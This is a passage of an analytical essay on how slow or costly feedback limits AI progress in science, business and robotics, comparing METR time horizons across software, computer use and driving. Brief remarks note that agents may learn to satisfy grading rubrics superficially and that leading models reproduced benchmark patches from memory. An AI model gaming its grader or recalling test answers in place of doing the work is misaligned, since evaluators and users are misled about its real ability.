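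Some results take time to produce, no matter who judges them. In a last attempt to rescue its paper, one of Kirgis and colleagues' agents tested a new method for nine hours on three high-end graphics processors, and the method failed. The agent could write the code for such a test quickly, but it couldn't learn the result until the run finished.

Biological experiments are slower and more expensive than coding tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and that many take days. A developer can try a coding task 64 times for a trivial sum, but 64 experiments at $1,000 each cost $64,000. If each experiment takes three days, 100 successive rounds take 300 days, even if laboratories run the experiments within each round in parallel.

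An AI scientist of this kind spends much of its time on a computer, but its environment also includes cells, chemicals and machines, so it faces nearly all the difficulties a robot does. Someone has to clean up and prepare new samples after each experiment, and a cell culture can't be restored from a snapshot. Companies such as Periodic Labs and Medra are building automated laboratories, which will run more experiments at once but won't make cells grow faster.

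### Ways to get a score sooner

Developers have several substitutes for a slow or expensive score. One is to use a small experiment to predict the result of a large one. Before training Composer 2, Cursor wanted to know whether extra training on code would make later RL more effective. The team gave three copies of a much smaller, 30-billion-parameter model different amounts of extra training, then identical RL. The copies that were better at predicting code before RL also earned higher rewards after it. This saved the team from running the full experiment three times, but three points from one smaller model can't reveal an effect that appears only in larger models.

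Small experiments can also miss a good idea. Suppose a new method raises a success rate from 50% to 60%, and an agent tests the old and new methods 50 times each. The standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.099, about as large as the improvement. A conventional significance test would detect the improvement only about 17% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the agent would need to test each method nearly 400 times. Kirgis and colleagues' agents treated weak tests as proof that an idea didn't work, which one of the reviewers called a "'proof by example' fallacy".

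Laboratories use a similar shortcut when they screen ideas in simulators before testing them physically. Kourabi and Patel describe this as the plan at Periodic Labs, which uses increasingly accurate simulators and saves physical experiments for the ideas that pass. Those experiments will expose bad ideas that passed by mistake, but nobody tests the good ideas that were wrongly screened out, so the lab may never discover those errors.

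A language model can also grade the work against a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers write most rubrics. OpenAI uses them to grade open-ended research tasks in its FrontierScience test. A rubric can also score the steps of a long attempt, so the model being trained doesn't have to learn from a single final score. Cursor reports in its account of Composer 2.5 that learning from a final score is getting harder as attempts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

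A rubric can reward only what the expert who wrote it thought of. If an agent solves a problem in a way the expert didn't foresee, it may lose points for skipping the expected steps. An agent may also learn to mention everything in the rubric without doing any of it well.

Kirgis and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence of how well models grade research. The agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewers. One was a separate copy of the agent that saw only the finished paper, and it did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. In its final reviews, it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as hand-picked examples. If models can recognise bad research more reliably than they produce good research, developers could use their verdicts as a training score, and Greenblatt's hope that models will learn from judging their own work would look more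 realistic.

The experiment can't show that, however, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times. The AI reviews also listed the fatal faults among many small ones, and the agents responded to all of them by adding caveats. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight. In RL, a lenient grader would do more damage, because training would push the model towards whatever that grader scored highly.

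Developers can also use past events whose outcomes they know. Much of the programming practice given to models works this way. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 old changes to public software projects. Its software looked for changes that came with tests, ran the tests before and after the human programmer's fix, and kept a task only if the fix made failing tests pass without breaking others. That left 21,336 tasks. Some of this work took the original programmers days or weeks, and a model can now get a score on it in minutes.

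A model may already know the outcomes of the events it practices on. Cursor reports that OpenAI stopped publishing results on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the correct patches from memory. A developer can restrict practice to events after the model's training data ends, but this leaves fewer events, and the newest ones have had the least time to produce an outcome.

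Historical records also show only the results of what people did. Old sales figures show how many customers bought a product at £20, but not how many would have left if an agent had charged £30. Software is an exception because a developer can run the agent's own patch against the old tests. For a price, a hiring decision or a medical treatment, someone has to estimate what would have happened, and the agent then learns from the estimate.

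### Success that depends on competitors

Business work is also hard to score because, as Narayanan pointed out, success is relative to competitors. Even better records of last year's market wouldn't show the right answer for this year.

Cotra agreed that such abilities are relative and gave an example from software. One could measure AI by the share of current problems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that AI solves instead of people. But Cotra and Narayanan note that once AI can solve one kind of problem, people will use it for all problems of that kind, and the problems that remain will be the ones it can't solve. The measure would then be a poor guide to how much the AI had improved.

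A developer could have agents run rival companies in a simulated market, where each agent would get a score quickly and face opponents that improve along with it. Programs have learned board games such as Go this way, by playing against themselves. But the rules of Go determine who wins, while success in a market depends on customers, so the developer would have to program what customers want before any of the companies had found out.

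## Have digital skills in fact improved faster?

If easily obtained feedback drives progress, AI should have improved faster at digital tasks than at physical ones, and fastest at the digital tasks that are easiest to reset, copy and score. Checking this requires a common scale, since a 60% score on a programming test and a 60% success rate at folding shirts aren't comparable. METR uses the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

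### Nine benchmarks on one scale

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks. METR ran no new tests. It took published scores, estimated how long each task takes a person, and fitted a curve. Without a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the curve is:

> ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%.

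Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both h and β. For these, METR assumed β = 0.6, the average on its own software and research tasks, and found the h that would produce the published score. With that β, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

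METR needed a different method for Tesla's driving system. It took the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over, and converted it into driving time. If disengagements come at random, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to 50% at t = k × ln 2, so a car that averages an hour between disengagements has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

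| Domain | Horizon of the best systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving system | No single figure in the text | About 20 months |

*Jolting hypothesis confirmed* (2025) reproduces METR's announcement of the results, which gives a median doubling time of about four months and a range of 2.5 to 17 months. METR's full post gives a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla, the slowest domain in either version. METR also included RLBench, a set of 18 simulated robot-arm tasks, but its written findings give no separate figure for RLBench. Simulated robots would be weak evidence here anyway, because they can be reset without manual work.

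Driving, the only domain with real machines, improved most slowly, as the feedback argument predicts. But the data cover a single product and come from volunteers and tracking apps. Drivers may also switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to confirm this.

Driving is also an unusual example of a task where feedback is hard to get, because nobody has to reset the road after each trip and many copies of the car drive at once. Collecting feedback is still difficult because crashes are dangerous and informative failures are rare, since a car that needs help once every ten hours has to drive that long to reveal one mistake.

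### The trouble with computer use

Computer use fits the argument badly. By March 2025, developers could restore a virtual machine, run hundreds of copies and score the results with a script. Yet METR estimated that the best time horizon for computer use was about one-fiftieth of those in other domains, or about two minutes if the horizon for software was 100 minutes. METR describes OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, as its only domain with a short horizon, which implies that Tesla's cars had a longer one.

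One explanation is poor tools. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failed attempts, often after the agent had planned the right steps. METR points out that poor tools might not explain the results on WebArena, where agents could read a web page's underlying structure and still did badly.

Patel blamed the lack of recorded computer use to learn from, and Douglas said AI companies had put their effort into coding. Both explanations seem plausible. Patel also argued that long attempts delay the score, but that can't explain failure on tasks that take two minutes.

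Scores can also be wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind DeltaBox, checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, including 10 of 57 on OSWorld. In eight of those ten, the checker had rejected a valid solution. The other two were broken tasks, including one that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. Training on wrong verdicts would penalise correct work, but there are far too few of them to account for a fifty-fold gap.

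The growth rate is more informative than the gap. METR found that computer-use skills were improving about as fast as software skills but were roughly two years behind. This lag is consistent with the 50-fold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. A late start caused by little data or little effort would produce this pattern, whereas a lasting obstacle to practice should also have slowed growth. Easily obtained feedback may therefore help set the pace of improvement, while other factors determine a skill's starting level.

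### Short tasks solved, long ones unfinished

OSWorld's original tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds, and people complete about 73% of them. In 2025, the best systems completed a little over 40%, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed the best system at 90.2% on a revised version of the test.

That success prompted a harder benchmark. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. The tasks run on 31 imitation web services. A simulated user answers the agent's questions, and in some tasks messages arrive midway and change what the agent has to do. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's policy, match receipts to bank charges, find employee details in an old report, deal with a new email and ask the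 user about an inconsistency.

| Test | Typical time for a person | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 2 minutes | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks fully completed | 1.6 hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 1.6 hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit, OpenAI's own run | 1.6 hours | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |

The first three rows date from June 2026 and the last from September. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that a task counts as complete only if all its checkpoints pass. There are about 27 checkpoints per task. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 95% of the time would earn 95% in partial credit but finish only 25% of its tasks. The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* should therefore be compared with 54.8%, though only loosely, because the set-ups may differ. The benchmark's official leaderboard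 can't settle the comparison because it was last updated on 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

In the June tests, completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison passed 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished a longer one. Agents now failed less from misclicking than from forgetting constraints, missing messages that arrived midway, guessing when they should have asked, and skipping checks. *OSWORLD 2.0* also reports that they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. An agent that doesn't notice its errors gets little benefit from being able to go back, as in the 100-step example.

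METR's formula gives a rough estimate of the horizon if we set β = 0.6 and treat every task as if it took the typical time. A success rate of 83.5% on two-minute tasks then implies a horizon of 13 minutes, and 20.6% on 1.6-hour tasks implies 20 minutes. METR warns of large errors when a horizon is far from a benchmark's typical task length, as both of these are, but the two estimates are close. Starting from a two-minute horizon in March 2025, doubling every four months would give about 27 minutes by June 2026, so computer use seems to have roughly kept up its earlier pace or fallen slightly behind it.

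Software agents also improved quickly. In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, with a plausible range of 170 to 729 for the last. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with 109 days on METR's older set of tasks, so the measured rate depends on the choice of tasks. METR corrected a further error in its measurements in March.

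In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that software forecasts she had made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative."

If software horizons were near 16 hours in mid-2026, they were about 50 to 75 times as long as those for computer use, about the same gap as in 2025. The comparison mixes different models and uses rough estimates, but it gives no sign that computer use was catching up.

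### How the forecasts turned out

Douglas said computer use was only slightly harder to practise than maths and coding, and he was right about short tasks. Scores on OSWorld roughly doubled in about a year, despite the shortage of recordings that Patel had pointed out.

Patel's forecast of slower progress did better on long tasks, at least until June. He had worried about attempts lasting two hours, and agents finished almost no tasks of that length. His point about expense also held up. In its best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, nearly ten times the $7.50 that Erdil and colleagues had assumed. At that price, a GRPO group of eight attempts would cost about $580. However, these are customer prices with the model reasoning at its maximum setting, and *OSWORLD 2.0* reports a cost of about $25 per attempt for GPT-5.5, which scored lower.

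The wait is also getting shorter. In OpenAI's latency simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. At 40 minutes per attempt, a hundred successive rounds would take under three days, compared with more than eight days at two hours per attempt.

Both men's dated predictions are harder to judge. Douglas was confident that models would handle receipts for expense reports by the end of 2026. OSWorld 2.0 includes an expense claim, which is close to that job, but the full-completion rate across all its tasks is 20.6%, too low to justify trusting an agent to file a claim unsupervised. Newer models may well do better. Douglas made no firm prediction about whole tax returns, and Patel gave even odds that a model could do his own taxes by 2028. None of the benchmarks here involves real suppliers who have to answer an email.

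So far, Patel seems right that agents would learn to do long computer tasks later than short ones. Partial credit rose from 54.8% to 72.6% within a few months, which suggests that the delay could be short, but only full-completion scores for the newer models would show whether they finish the tasks.

### Measuring real robots

Nobody seems to have measured a comparable time horizon for real robots. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that few benchmarks in any field report how long their tasks take people. Robotics also has no standard benchmark.

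Several models now score 97% or more on the simulated LIBERO tasks, the most widely reported robot test. Kadam and Parsa explain that such scores guarantee little. In one follow-up test, two models that had scored above 90% fell to 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions. In another, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

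Testing physical robots has the same practical limits as training them. RoboArena divides the work among seven institutions with the same type of robot. Evaluators compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which, and have made more than 600 comparisons. These comparisons rank policies well but don't show how far robots as a whole have advanced. METR's software evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but METR says repairs and checking extend the process to a week or two.

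The best overall measure may be a task-by-task review by Epoch AI. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, judged what autonomous robots could do in February 2026 from demonstrations, deployments and interviews. These are their five industrial tasks:

| Task | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
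| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | A claimed 95% over one hour, about four times slower than a worker |
| Inserting small objects such as keys | Serious limits in the lab | Often 3 to 5 times slower than a person, with no proof that it works on new objects |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | Serious limits in the lab | Robots can use open ports, but none has tried the full task |
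| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |

Robots also deliver food and inspect remote sites commercially, but they still do most household tasks only in the lab. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is *transfer*, the ability to handle new objects and places without retraining. They consider speed less important, since a slow robot can work 20 hours a day.

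The order of the tasks partly fits Karpathy's conditions. In a warehouse, the next item is always waiting, and a sensor can detect whether the last one reached the right container. A half-built dressing table is harder to reset and to score. But picking is also simpler than assembling furniture, and companies can design a warehouse around the robot, so easy feedback may not be why picking came first.

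Digital agents can clearly finish longer tasks than robots can. They complete software tasks that take experts hours, while no robot has assembled a flat-pack table. It is harder to tell whether digital agents are also improving faster, because the robot review covers only one point in time and Tesla's cars are the only physical system with a measured trend.

### Too many differences at once

Even a good measure for robots wouldn't isolate the effect of feedback, because software also had far more money and existing data behind it. Computer use shares most of software's advantages in resets and copies, yet its horizon was some 50 times shorter. If differences in data, effort and tools can produce a gap that large between two digital skills, they could also account for much of the gap between software and robots.

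The choice of benchmarks biases the comparison further. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with RL. Digital work with expensive feedback, such as running a company or following up with suppliers, hardly appears in the data. The nine benchmarks therefore compare driving with the digital work that is easiest to practise. People may also build benchmarks mainly for skills that are about to improve.

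Digital skills and robotics are also becoming harder to separate. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, general models with suitable control software matched or beat policies trained for specific tasks on many robot benchmarks. In an early evaluation, Astra did this without any training on the tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that coding agents such as Claude Code, sometimes unmodified, now write robot programs as well.

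It is uncertain how much of this will carry over to hardware. *RobotWorld* (2026), which tests general agents on simulated robots, calls physical deployment "an open test". A real scene also keeps moving while the model computes its next action, a delay that *Roboclock* (2026) includes in its tests. If the skills carry over, robots will have gained from practice that used no robot time, much as Cotra imagined an AI lawyer gaining from video games. Faster progress in robotics would then not be evidence that robot feedback had become easier to get.
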